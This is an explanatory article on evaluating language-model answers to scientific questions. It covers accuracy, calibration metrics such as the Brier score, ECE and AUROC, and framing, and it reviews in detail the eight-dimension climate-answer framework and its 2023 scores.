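# Measuring accuracy, uncertainty and framing in language-model answers on scientific questions

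## What is scored in a scientific answer

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them whether a drug works or how fast the seas are rising. Researchers measure the quality of the answers with evaluation frameworks, which consist of a set of questions, a list of qualities to score and a scoring procedure. The scores may come from human experts, comparison with an answer key or a second language model.

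Frameworks differ in how many qualities they score (one for climate answers uses eight), but most of what they score falls under four. Accuracy is whether the scientific content of an answer is right or, over many questions, the share of answers that are right. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. Framing is the choice of emphasis, comparison, scope and tone that shapes how a reader interprets the same facts. Presentational quality is how clear, fluent and well-formed an answer is, whether or not it is true. It includes linguistic correctness (correct grammar, spelling and punctuation), which some frameworks call just "correctness". That name is confusing because an answer with perfect spelling can still be scientifically wrong.

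A reader with no training in the subject can quickly judge an answer's presentational quality but has little means of judging the other three. This can mislead the reader, because a well-presented answer can still be poor in the others.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose researchers randomly assign 10,000 middle-aged adults to a new treatment and 10,000 to no treatment. Over five years, 20 people in the untreated group and 10 in the treated group have a stroke, so the risk is 2 in 1,000 without treatment and 1 in 1,000 with it. Because there were so few strokes, chance could explain much of the difference. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, runs from a 77% reduction in risk to a 7% increase.

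Here are four answers to the question of whether the treatment prevents strokes:

- Sound: "Probably. In one trial of middle-aged adults, the treatment cut the five-year risk of stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but strokes were too rare to be sure of the benefit."
- Too certain: "Yes. The treatment is proven to cut the five-year risk of stroke in middle-aged adults from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000."
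- Slanted: "Probably. In one trial, the treatment halved the risk of stroke."
- False: "Probably not. In one trial of middle-aged adults, the treatment raised the five-year risk of stroke from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but strokes were too rare to be sure of the harm."

| Answer | Accuracy | Calibration (fit of the wording to the evidence) | Framing | Presentational quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
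| Sound | Right | Fits | Fair | Good |
| Too certain | Right | Too confident | Fair | Good |
| Slanted | Right | Fits | Omits the starting risk and the age group | Good |
| False | Wrong | Suitably cautious, but about a false claim | Fair in form | Good |

All four answers read well, so a presentation score cannot distinguish them. Spelling mistakes in the sound answer would lower only its presentation score. The false answer has the cautious tone and full set of numbers that a careful reader looks for, and readers would have to compare it with the trial to discover that it swaps the two groups. The slanted answer contains no false statements, so it would pass a claim-by-claim fact-check.

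The answer that is too certain is the hardest to score. A strict grader could treat "proven" as a factual error and take marks off for accuracy as well as for certainty, so a framework has to tell its graders to judge the finding separately from the certainty attached to it. Strictly speaking, calibration is a property of a set of answers, and for a single answer a grader can only judge whether the wording suits the evidence. If the model had added that it was 100% confident in this answer, and the grader had marked the answer right, a purely numerical score would count that confidence as perfect, even though the answer overstates how certain the research is.

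### Confidence in the answer and certainty of the evidence

Evidence certainty is how strongly the research supports a claim. The standard scale in medicine is called GRADE. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain how to use it in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, written for reviews by Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of health studies. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating for risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, and indirectness, meaning that the evidence concerns different people or outcomes from the ones in question.

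One of Schünemann and colleagues' worked examples resembles the stroke trial. Compression stockings on long flights cut the risk of a clot in a surface vein by an estimated 55%, but the confidence interval included no effect, so the evidence was rated moderate. The stroke trial has the same weakness and would be rated moderate at best. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) explains that a moderate grade means the true effect is likely to be close to the estimate but may be substantially different. "Proven" is too strong for that grade, and "probably" is about right. Schünemann and colleagues use "probably" for a moderate-certainty result in another example, and "may" for low-certainty results.

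A model's confidence is the chance it gives that its own answer is correct, which is different from the strength of the evidence. When asked how strong the evidence for the stroke treatment is, a model might answer "moderate at best" and state 95% confidence in that answer. It might also give the melting point of an obscure compound with only 40% confidence, although chemists measured it precisely decades ago. A hedge such as "it is unclear whether the treatment works" could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the research is unsettled. Readers need to know which, because they can look up what the model doesn't know, but there may be no answer to find if the research is unsettled.

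*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds of uncertainty that experts report, direct uncertainty about a fact or number and indirect uncertainty about the quality of the knowledge behind it. For the stroke trial, the confidence interval expresses direct uncertainty and a GRADE rating expresses indirect uncertainty. The paper also gives an example of readers mistaking the strength of the evidence for the size of the risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link to cancer equally strong for both. Many people took this to mean that the two are equally dangerous.

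Evidence certainty differs from truth too, since later studies sometimes overturn a well-supported claim. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 models on clinical claims, including 395 in favour of practices that were standard until a randomised trial went against them. Those claims were well supported at the time but false. When asked to place claims on a four-level scale of evidence strength, the typical model chose the right level 22% of the time, slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing. A simple statistical readout of the models' internal activity identified the right level 47% of the time.

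A classifier that used only the words in each claim did better than the internal readout, so the readout may reflect little more than vocabulary. It is therefore weak evidence that the models represent how strong the evidence is but fail to report it. The grades are also rough, since about 96% of the graded claims came from single trials that an automated tool had ranked for risk of bias, without an expert panel. The models were open-weight ones (anyone can download and run them) with at most 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems of 2026. The safest reading is that a model's stated evidence grade needs to be tested separately, because a good accuracy score does not show that the grade is right.

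### Scoring stated confidence

Numerical confidence is easier to score, given enough answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five and gets four right, then states 60% on the other five and gets two right. Its accuracy is 6 out of 10.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

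Here $N$ is the number of answers, $c_j$ is the confidence stated on answer $j$ (from 0 to 1), and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

| Stated confidence | Outcome | Answers | Squared gap for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Right | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | Wrong | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | Right | 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 |

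The totals add up to 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225. One confident mistake accounts for more than a third of it. A model scores best on average when its stated confidence matches its real chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, a stated confidence of 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for 100% and 0.25 for 50%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

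$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. In the example, the 90% bin has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.1, and the 60% bin has an accuracy of 40%, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. On average, the model's confidence is 15 points away from its accuracy, in this case always too high. (Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, uses a variant that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the root.)

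A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence figures don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Suppose the model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence in every one. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is zero. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that such a model is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular question. They add that calibration depends on the mix of questions. If five of the ten questions were on physics, with four right answers, and five on medicine, with two, a constant 60% would be 20 points too low for physics and 20 points too high for medicine.

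The constant model lacks discrimination, the tendency of right answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

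The original ten answers contain 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. The table compares this model with the constant one and with a version that corrects its 90% confidence to 80% and its 60% to 40%.

| Confidence on the same ten answers | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
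|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0.200 | 0 | 0.71 |

Correcting the numbers improves the ECE but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. For the same reason, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, a model could inflate all its confidences by an equal amount without changing its AUROC. So neither measure can replace the other. The Brier score depends on both the calibration and the order of the confidences, and here the constant model has the worst score. The score has three parts. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy (0.025 for the original model). Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy (0.040). The third part depends only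 on overall accuracy (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240). The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus the third part, which for the original model is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225. For the constant model, reliability and resolution are both zero, so its score is 0.240.

Real models come close to the constant case. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long answers, mostly to science questions, from up to 20 open-weight models. When asked for a confidence figure, most models kept giving the same few high numbers, and in models trained to follow instructions those numbers were unrelated to accuracy. Müller and colleagues warn that the ECE can still look low if a model's usual number happens to be near its average accuracy. They also put each question to a model ten times and counted how often it reached the same answer,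 and this frequency did track accuracy. Matta and colleagues found the same contrast in a Qwen model on 1,500 factual questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.83 for agreement among 16 repeated answers.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that confidence signals with similar ECEs can differ widely in resolution. Stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and a signal from inside the model all had an ECE of about 0.04, but the agreement signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The three figures came from partly different sets of questions, so the comparison is loose.

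The timing of the model's confidence statement also matters. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.50 on mathematics problems when it gave its confidence before solving them and 0.79 when it did so afterwards.

An accurate model does not necessarily state its confidence well. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. Because the Brier score also improves with accuracy, that model's stated confidence must have worsened its score considerably. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states correspondingly low confidence.

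### Two kinds of framing

Framing has no comparable formula, and researchers in communication and political science do not fully agree on what the word covers. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two kinds. Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words, such as "95% employment" and "5% unemployment". Emphasis framing selects different facts, as when one politician talks about the cost of a policy and another about whom it helps. *The End of Framing as we Know it* (Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar, 2016) describes equivalence framing as changing how a communicator presents a piece of information, and emphasis framing as changing which information the audience gets.

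In the best-known experiment on equivalence framing, which Druckman recounts, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When they described the certain outcome as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When they described the same outcome as "400 people will die", 78% chose the gamble.

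Even equivalent wordings can carry different information. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support and one-third do not. A speaker who chooses to mention the supporters also hints at a personal opinion.

On its own, "halves the risk" is emphasis framing, because it gives the ratio and leaves out the size of the change. A fall from 10% to 5% halves a risk and so does a fall from 2% to 1%, as *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* points out. A reader therefore can't get from "halves the risk" to "2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000", although the reverse is easy. Health researchers often treat the choice between relative and absolute figures as a matter of wording. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* calls it "statistical framing" and describes the two as expressing the same effect,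 which is true only if the reader also has the starting risk. The slanted answer also leaves out the age group, which turns a result about middle-aged adults into something close to a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. An older reader might reasonably take it to apply to them.

The omission affects how people judge a treatment. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* pooled 35 studies with 83 comparisons. Readers understood relative and absolute figures about equally well, but they perceived effects as larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and more persuasive (by 0.66) when the figures were relative. Health professionals responded as the public did. The studies measured impressions and intentions, not what people later did. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the real example of mammography screening,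 which "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" or, from the same data, means that one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of the disease.

Cacciatore and colleagues want researchers to drop the general term "framing" and study only equivalence framing, in which the same fact is worded differently. They argue that the effect of selecting different facts, known as emphasis framing, is hard to tell apart from ordinary persuasion. Brugman replies that politicians and journalists do select facts, so experiments with equivalent wordings alone would miss much of what they do. The same applies to a model's answer to a scientific question, which has to leave out most of the literature. A tester can check for equivalence framing by rewording a fact and watching whether readers respond differently, but scoring emphasis framing requires a judgement about which facts belonged in the answer. Medicine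 already has written guidance for some of this judgement. Schünemann and colleagues ask reviewers to report the relative effect, the absolute effect and the population that the evidence covers, and the slanted answer gives only one of these three.

### Agreement between graders

Where a score rests on judgement, evaluators usually have two or more people grade the same answers and report how well they agree. Raw agreement overstates the graders' consistency because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two people each pass 90 of 100 answers and fail 10. If they did so at random, they would still agree on about 82 answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two graders agree on 90 answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.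 A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction using disagreement: $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of graders and missing grades, and on a five-point scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Both statistics measure only consistency, so two graders who are equally taken in by a fluent false answer still count as agreeing perfectly on it.

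## The eight-dimension climate framework

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first frameworks to score these qualities separately. It divides the quality of a climate answer into eight dimensions. Style, clarity, linguistic correctness and tone are "presentational" and concern how the answer reads. Accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty are "epistemological" and concern how well the answer conveys the science. Google DeepMind and communication researchers at the University of Zurich released the framework in 2023 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

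### What raters look for

For each dimension, a rater reads a statement such as "The answer is accurate" and chooses a point on a scale from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely), where 3 means "neither". A rater who chooses 1 or 2 must also pick at least one issue from a list for that dimension. The eight lists contain 30 specific issues in total, and each list ends with "other".

| Dimension | The rater agrees if the answer... | Issues to choose from |
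|---|---|---|
| Style | is presented well for a general audience | too informal, too long, too short, inconsistent, repetitive |
| Clarity | is easy to understand | sentences too long, too technical, hard numbers or formulae |
| Linguistic correctness | has no language mistakes | incomplete sentence, spelling, punctuation, grammar |
| Tone | is neutral and unbiased | biased, persuasive, too negative |
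| Accuracy | is accurate | incorrect, science out of context, self-contradictory, anecdotal, misused terms |
| Specificity | keeps to what the question asks | irrelevant, vague |
| Completeness | covers everything the question asks | main parts missing, region missing, time range missing, too little detail, relevant science ignored |
| Uncertainty | conveys the uncertainty involved | degree of certainty missing, scientific agreement missing, contrary evidence missing |

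Style, clarity and linguistic correctness concern presentational quality. Tone fits less well in that group and is better understood as part of framing, because a slanted answer can be easy to read. Specificity and completeness also partly concern framing, because they penalise a poor selection of facts. The uncertainty dimension measures whether the wording suits the evidence. The framework doesn't measure numerical calibration, because the models never give a confidence figure.

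A rater can mark an answer down on the accuracy dimension for relying on anecdotes or taking a finding out of context, even if every statement in it is correct.

### Where the dimensions come from

Most of the dimensions come from research on how the public takes in scientific information. Bulian and colleagues base the style dimension on work suggesting that colloquial language makes information less credible, that short snippets give people an unearned "feeling of knowing", and that long texts need more attention than many readers want to give. They support the clarity dimension with studies of jargon. For tone, they cite research that found climate messages can work better when they don't lean towards an ideology or use strongly positive or negative language.

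The epistemological dimensions have a similar basis. Accuracy is partly a general principle of science communication and partly a response to the known tendency of language models to make things up. Specificity draws on evidence that people find local information more relevant. Completeness comes from guidance that an answer should address every part of the question and reflect the breadth and depth of what scientists know. The main argument for including uncertainty is that people need to know how confident scientists are and how far they agree. One cited study, van der Linden et al. (2015), describes scientific consensus on climate change as a "gateway belief" that can lead people to support action.

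Two presentational dimensions also borrow from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an earlier scheme for assessing translations using a typology of errors. The rules on spelling, grammar and punctuation follow MQM, as do some of the style issues. The framework may borrow only these language criteria because a climate answer, unlike a translation, has no original to check it against.

The cited studies don't all support their dimensions equally well. One source for the claim that language mistakes damage credibility is Mollick's *The dynamics of crowdfunding* (2014), which is about people raising money for projects. Expecting readers of science to react to mistakes as funders do is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. The evidence against informal style includes a study of how students perceive instructors who use positive slang, a setting that also differs from written answers about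 climate. The evidence on consensus is closer to the subject but more mixed. Bulian and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chinn and Hart on the effects of consensus messages, whose subtitle includes the phrase "inconsistent findings".

Many of the studies used to justify the eight qualities are about how a message affects its audience, such as whether people trust it or find it relevant. Raters in the climate study judged the answers themselves, and nobody measured what readers learned or came to believe. The research therefore supports choosing these qualities, but it doesn't show that an answer with a higher score informs people better.

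The framework also leaves out some of what the literature recommends. Bulian and colleagues list three requirements for good presentation: comprehensible text, helpful layout and visuals, and appropriate references. They score only the first. They also leave the presentation of research methods out of the epistemological dimensions.

### The questions, answers and raters

Climate science had no standard test of knowledge to build on, unlike medicine, so the team assembled 300 questions, 100 from each of three sources:

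- Popular searches: questions that people in the United States often typed into Google about climate change and global warming between 2020 and 2022.
- Myths: claims debunked on the website Skeptical Science, which the team reworded as questions. An example is "Do volcanos emit more CO2 than humans?"
- Wikipedia: questions that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote from paragraphs in climate-related articles.

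GPT-4 wrote 15,265 questions from Wikipedia paragraphs, and automatic classifiers discarded those that were off topic, repetitive, impossible to understand without the paragraph, or too narrow. The filter for narrow questions removed the most, 5,472, including one about why a particular French nuclear reactor had shut down on a particular day. About 5,400 questions remained, and the team sampled from them evenly across nine topics. Narrow factual questions often have a single undisputed answer, so removing them gave this third of the set a larger share of questions where uncertainty and completeness matter.

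Seven models answered all 300 questions in September and October 2023, without access to search. The prompt described the model as an expert on climate change communication and specified a paragraph of three to four sentences. This plain prompt matches how most people use chatbots and avoids favoring whichever model responds best to elaborate instructions.

Three raters from a pool of 32 scored each answer. Everyone in the pool had at least an undergraduate degree in a field related to climate or the environment, or in another discipline with coursework on the subject. Each had also completed a tutorial and passed an admission test that required finding the flaws in three sample answers. Raters could look something up briefly but weren't supposed to do extensive research.

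Raters had no reference answers. They relied on their own knowledge and on GPT-4's critiques of each answer, which quoted Wikipedia passages for the epistemological dimensions. These critiques lowered the scores considerably, so a rating of 2 or 4 has no fixed meaning outside this set-up. Comparisons between dimensions and between models are safer to rely on than the absolute scores.

### The scores from 2023

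The table gives the average ratings for four of the seven models. ChatGPT here is the version based on GPT-3.5, Falcon-180B-Chat is an open-weight model, and text-davinci-002 is an older OpenAI model from the InstructGPT series.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Falcon-180B-Chat | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.35 | 4.54 | 4.36 | 3.22 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.56 | 4.39 | 3.63 |
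| Linguistic correctness | 4.38 | 4.58 | 4.41 | 3.82 |
| Tone | 3.26 | 3.06 | 3.37 | 3.17 |
| Accuracy | 3.67 | 3.48 | 3.81 | 2.81 |
| Specificity | 3.13 | 2.71 | 3.15 | 2.49 |
| Completeness | 2.61 | 2.26 | 2.73 | 2.32 |
| Uncertainty | 2.21 | 2.05 | 2.55 | 2.35 |

GPT-4's answers read well, but raters were much less satisfied with their content. GPT-4 scored 2.21 on uncertainty, close to "disagree" with the statement that the answer conveys the uncertainty involved. Raters selected the issue "degree of certainty missing" in about 77% of their ratings of GPT-4, "too little detail" in 61%, and "incorrect" in only 4%. By these ratings, GPT-4 seldom said anything false about the climate in 2023, and its answers lost marks mainly for omitting uncertainty and detail.

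The issue labels also help explain why ChatGPT has a lower accuracy score than GPT-4, although raters called its answers incorrect slightly less often (3.2% of ratings, against 4.4%). The difference is mostly in the "anecdotal" label, which raters applied in 19% of ChatGPT's ratings and under 3% of GPT-4's. ChatGPT's lower score therefore doesn't mean that raters found its answers false more often.

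Models that did well on other dimensions did not always do well on uncertainty. The old text-davinci-002 had the lowest accuracy of the seven models but the second-highest uncertainty score, though its lead over GPT-4 was too small to be statistically reliable. Falcon scored highest on all four epistemological dimensions, but was still well below the midpoint on completeness and uncertainty.

Tone is the exception among the presentational dimensions. All seven models scored between 3.06 and 3.41 on it, and raters called GPT-4 "biased" in 30% of ratings. Raters could be strict. In one published example, a model was asked whether volcanoes emit more CO2 than humans. It correctly answered no, gave a comparison from the US Geological Survey, and added that greenhouse gases from human activities are the main driver of human-induced climate change. Raters gave this answer 2.0 for tone, compared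 with 4.3 for another that gave only the figures for both sources. Bulian and colleagues explain that the first answer assigned blame, which the question hadn't asked about.

The last sentence of that answer is off topic, which the specificity dimension already covers. It is debatable whether the sentence is also biased, because it states mainstream science. Many of the questions came from a list of myths, so a correct answer often has to contradict what the person asking seems to believe. If raters mistake a plain statement of the evidence for persuasion, a low tone score may partly reflect the subject of the question.

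### What was wrong with the "ice age" answer

Bulian and colleagues use one answer to the question "Are we heading towards an ice age?" to illustrate a pattern they saw in many models. The answer begins with a no. Its second sentence reports a scientific consensus that human activities are warming the planet at an unprecedented rate, and its third lists consequences such as heatwaves, rising seas and changes in rainfall. The fourth explains that ice ages develop over thousands of years and that the current warming doesn't fit the start of one.

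All of this is correct, but the first complaint is that most of it is unnecessary. Bulian and colleagues refer to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative, with speakers expected to give as much relevant information as the other person needs and no more. The sentence about heatwaves and sea levels does little to answer the question, yet it takes up about a quarter of the text.

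Their second complaint is that the answer appeals to "scientific consensus" without giving the evidence behind it. A human expert might instead cite temperature records from the land, the atmosphere and the oceans. Some readers may see a bare mention of consensus as an argument from authority. Bulian and colleagues cite research by Orchinik and colleagues (2023) suggesting that such appeals can be surprisingly ineffective, because their effect depends on how credible people already think scientists are.

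This is in tension with the argument for the uncertainty dimension, which relies partly on the benefits of telling people about consensus. That dimension also includes the issue label "scientific agreement missing". The two positions are compatible if a good answer reports the agreement and also gives the evidence for it. But the ratings don't directly reward that combination, and a model that added "scientists agree that..." to every answer would avoid the label while repeating the habit that the team criticises.

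Bulian and colleagues also go a little too far in criticizing the answer's length. They write that most of what follows the first sentence is, strictly speaking, unnecessary, but the fourth sentence gives the reason for the answer, which a reader worried about an ice age probably wants. Their own raters disliked bare answers. When a model was asked whether the name "global warming" had been changed to "climate change" and replied "Yes", they gave it 2.6 for clarity, compared with 4.6 for an answer that explained the difference between the terms.

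### Naming the dimensions in the prompt

If models do badly on uncertainty because prompts don't ask for it, asking should help. In November 2023, the team had GPT-4 answer the questions again with two prompts, the original basic one and a longer one. The longer prompt described a good answer as concise, clear, neutral, accurate, specific to the question, comprehensive, and open about scientific uncertainty where it exists. It covered every dimension except linguistic correctness.

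| Dimension | Basic prompt | Longer prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.33 | 4.10 | −0.23 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.24 | −0.10 |
| Linguistic correctness | 4.43 | 4.29 | −0.14 |
| Tone | 3.34 | 3.59 | +0.25 |
| Accuracy | 3.77 | 3.92 | +0.15 |
| Specificity | 3.29 | 3.46 | +0.17 |
| Completeness | 2.72 | 2.97 | +0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 2.73 | 2.92 | +0.19 |

All four epistemological scores and tone rose, while the other three presentational scores fell. Bulian and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between how well an answer reads and how well it conveys the science. This is plausible for style and clarity, since packing more facts and qualifications into a few sentences makes them harder to read. It is harder to see why stating uncertainty would cause mistakes in spelling or grammar. Linguistic correctness may have fallen because raters who found a text dense marked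 it down on everything to do with language.

The comparison between models only weakly supports a trade-off between presentation and epistemological quality. ChatGPT had the best style, clarity and linguistic correctness but scored poorly on the epistemological dimensions, and GPT-4 beat it on all four. However, text-davinci-002 did badly on both presentation and epistemological quality, and Falcon had the best content of the seven models and matched GPT-4 on style and clarity.

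The gains were also modest. Even when the prompt included the criteria, GPT-4 scored just below the midpoint on completeness and uncertainty. With the basic prompt, its uncertainty score was 2.73 in November, up from 2.21 a few weeks earlier. OpenAI had released a new version of GPT-4 in between, which changed both the answers and the critiques that raters saw. That change moved the score more than twice as much as the longer prompt did, which is a good reason not to compare scores from different rounds of testing.

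### Can a source check replace the ratings?

Expert ratings are slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to check attribution, meaning whether an identified source supports the answer. The team compared the two methods on GPT-4's answers.

First, GPT-4 picked out one to three key statements from each answer and named a Wikipedia article that should support them. It produced a usable article for 88% of the questions. It then selected the three most relevant paragraphs for each statement, and human raters judged whether those paragraphs supported it. An answer counted as fully supported if all its key statements were supported, and as unsupported if none were.

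Of the 230 answers in this test, 7% were fully supported, 39% were partly supported and 54% had no support. The team calculated the rank correlation between support and each epistemological score, where 1 would mean that better-supported answers always scored higher and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlations were 0.03 for accuracy, −0.06 for specificity, −0.02 for completeness and 0.002 for uncertainty, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

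A source check can't measure completeness because it covers only what an answer contains, not what it omits. One answer said that the public became aware of carbon dioxide's effect on the climate around the late 20th century, and Wikipedia fully supported it. Raters gave it only 1.6 for completeness, after a critique pointed out that it left out scientists' warnings from 1966 and 1972.

The near-zero figure for accuracy is more surprising, since a statement with a source behind it ought to be true more often than one without. The likely reason is that GPT-4 wrote its answers first and then looked for support in three paragraphs of a single Wikipedia article, so "no support" often means that the search failed. Raters gave 4.7 for accuracy to an answer about climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles) for which the test had found no support. Across 1,033 judgements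 of key statements, the paragraphs contradicted the statement only four times.

The experiment gives good reason not to replace ratings with this kind of check, as Bulian and colleagues conclude. It is weaker evidence about answers that a model writes directly from sources, where a missing source would be a more serious sign of a problem.

### Is a short answer too short to be complete?

The answers were limited to three or four sentences, which is too short to cover a climate question fully. Bulian and colleagues accept that this limit makes it harder to score well on completeness and uncertainty, but they don't think it fully explains the low completeness scores, because the models filled some of the space with generalities.

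Raters said that GPT-4's answers contained too little detail in 61% of ratings but called them too short in only 0.3%, which suggests they wanted denser answers more than longer ones. Length also doesn't explain the differences in completeness between models. Falcon and ChatGPT both wrote about 84 words per answer on average, but Falcon scored 2.73 on completeness and ChatGPT scored 2.26. GPT-4 wrote about 93 words and scored lower than Falcon.

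The team never varied the length limit, so the study doesn't show whether the same models would have scored 3 or 4 with 300 words. A low completeness score shows what a reader gets from a short paragraph and can't be taken as a measure of the model's knowledge.

Completeness also conflicts with specificity, which penalises going beyond the question. In an example about how much cows contribute to climate change, GPT-4's critiques faulted two answers for not mentioning ways to reduce the emissions, which the question hadn't asked about. Raters ignored this criticism for one answer and gave it 4.6 for completeness. They gave the other answer, which had less context, a 2. The raters had no list of what a complete answer should contain, so they had to decide for themselves what the question covered.

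### Should settled facts carry uncertainty?

Hedging every answer would be a mistake. Volcanoes emit far less carbon dioxide than people do, and an answer that called this "likely" would mislead the reader about the strength of the evidence. According to the raters' instructions, it may be appropriate not to mention uncertainty at all, and the issue applies only when the degree of certainty is not given "when it should be".

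The standard seems to have been looser in practice. One question was whether the climate scientist James Hansen had predicted that a New York highway would be underwater in 20 years, which is a question about what someone said. One answer was that he hadn't, and that he had predicted a sea-level rise of about two feet by 2100. GPT-4's critique was that the answer didn't convey the uncertainty of climate predictions, and it quoted a general statement from Wikipedia about weather and water forecasts. The raters gave the answer 2.3 for uncertainty.

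In another example, the question was how extra carbon dioxide affects the minerals in crops. The critique was that the answer didn't discuss the uncertain benefits of higher yields or of farmland that might appear as frozen ground thaws. Neither has much to do with minerals, but the answer's average uncertainty score was 1.6.

Two examples can't show how common this was, but they make it unsafe to read the 77% figure as the share of answers in which GPT-4 left out a real scientific doubt. Measuring that share would require an independent record of how certain each claim is, like a GRADE rating in medicine, and the framework doesn't have one.

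The dimension also combines two opposite faults, because an answer can lose marks for presenting an open question as settled or for failing to say that scientists agree. Readers can't tell from a score of 2.21 which fault occurred, but they can from the issue labels. Raters selected "scientific agreement missing" for GPT-4 in only 10% of ratings.

### Why there is no single total

Bulian and colleagues chose not to combine the eight scores into one, because that would require weighting each dimension and they expect the right weights to differ between uses. A teacher who wants a text for children may care most about clarity, while a city planner may need a full account of the uncertainty.

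The study's scores show that the models' ranking on a combined score would depend on the weights. ChatGPT averages 4.19 on the four presentational dimensions to GPT-4's 4.08, and GPT-4 averages 2.91 on the four epistemological dimensions to ChatGPT's 2.63. GPT-4 would lead in most totals, but ChatGPT would lead if presentation had more than about 73% of the weight. A simple average of all eight scores gives GPT-4 a respectable 3.49, but good grammar then offsets missing uncertainty and hides the weakness that the study was best placed to find.

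This choice means the framework can't be used to determine which model is best, which is what many users of a benchmark want to know. A compromise, which the paper doesn't explore, would be to set a minimum score for each dimension, so that a high score for style couldn't make up for a low one for accuracy.

### What later climate work kept and changed

Far more capable models have since replaced all seven, so the scores are now a historical record, but the main finding is still reported. In *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that AI answers on climate often have higher presentational than epistemological quality. Their review cites the 2023 results for this and shares an author with the 2023 study. They add that specialised systems such as ChatClimate and ClimateGPT have done better than general-purpose models in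 some evaluations, and they warn that studies in this field differ so much in models, prompts and settings that their results are hard to compare.

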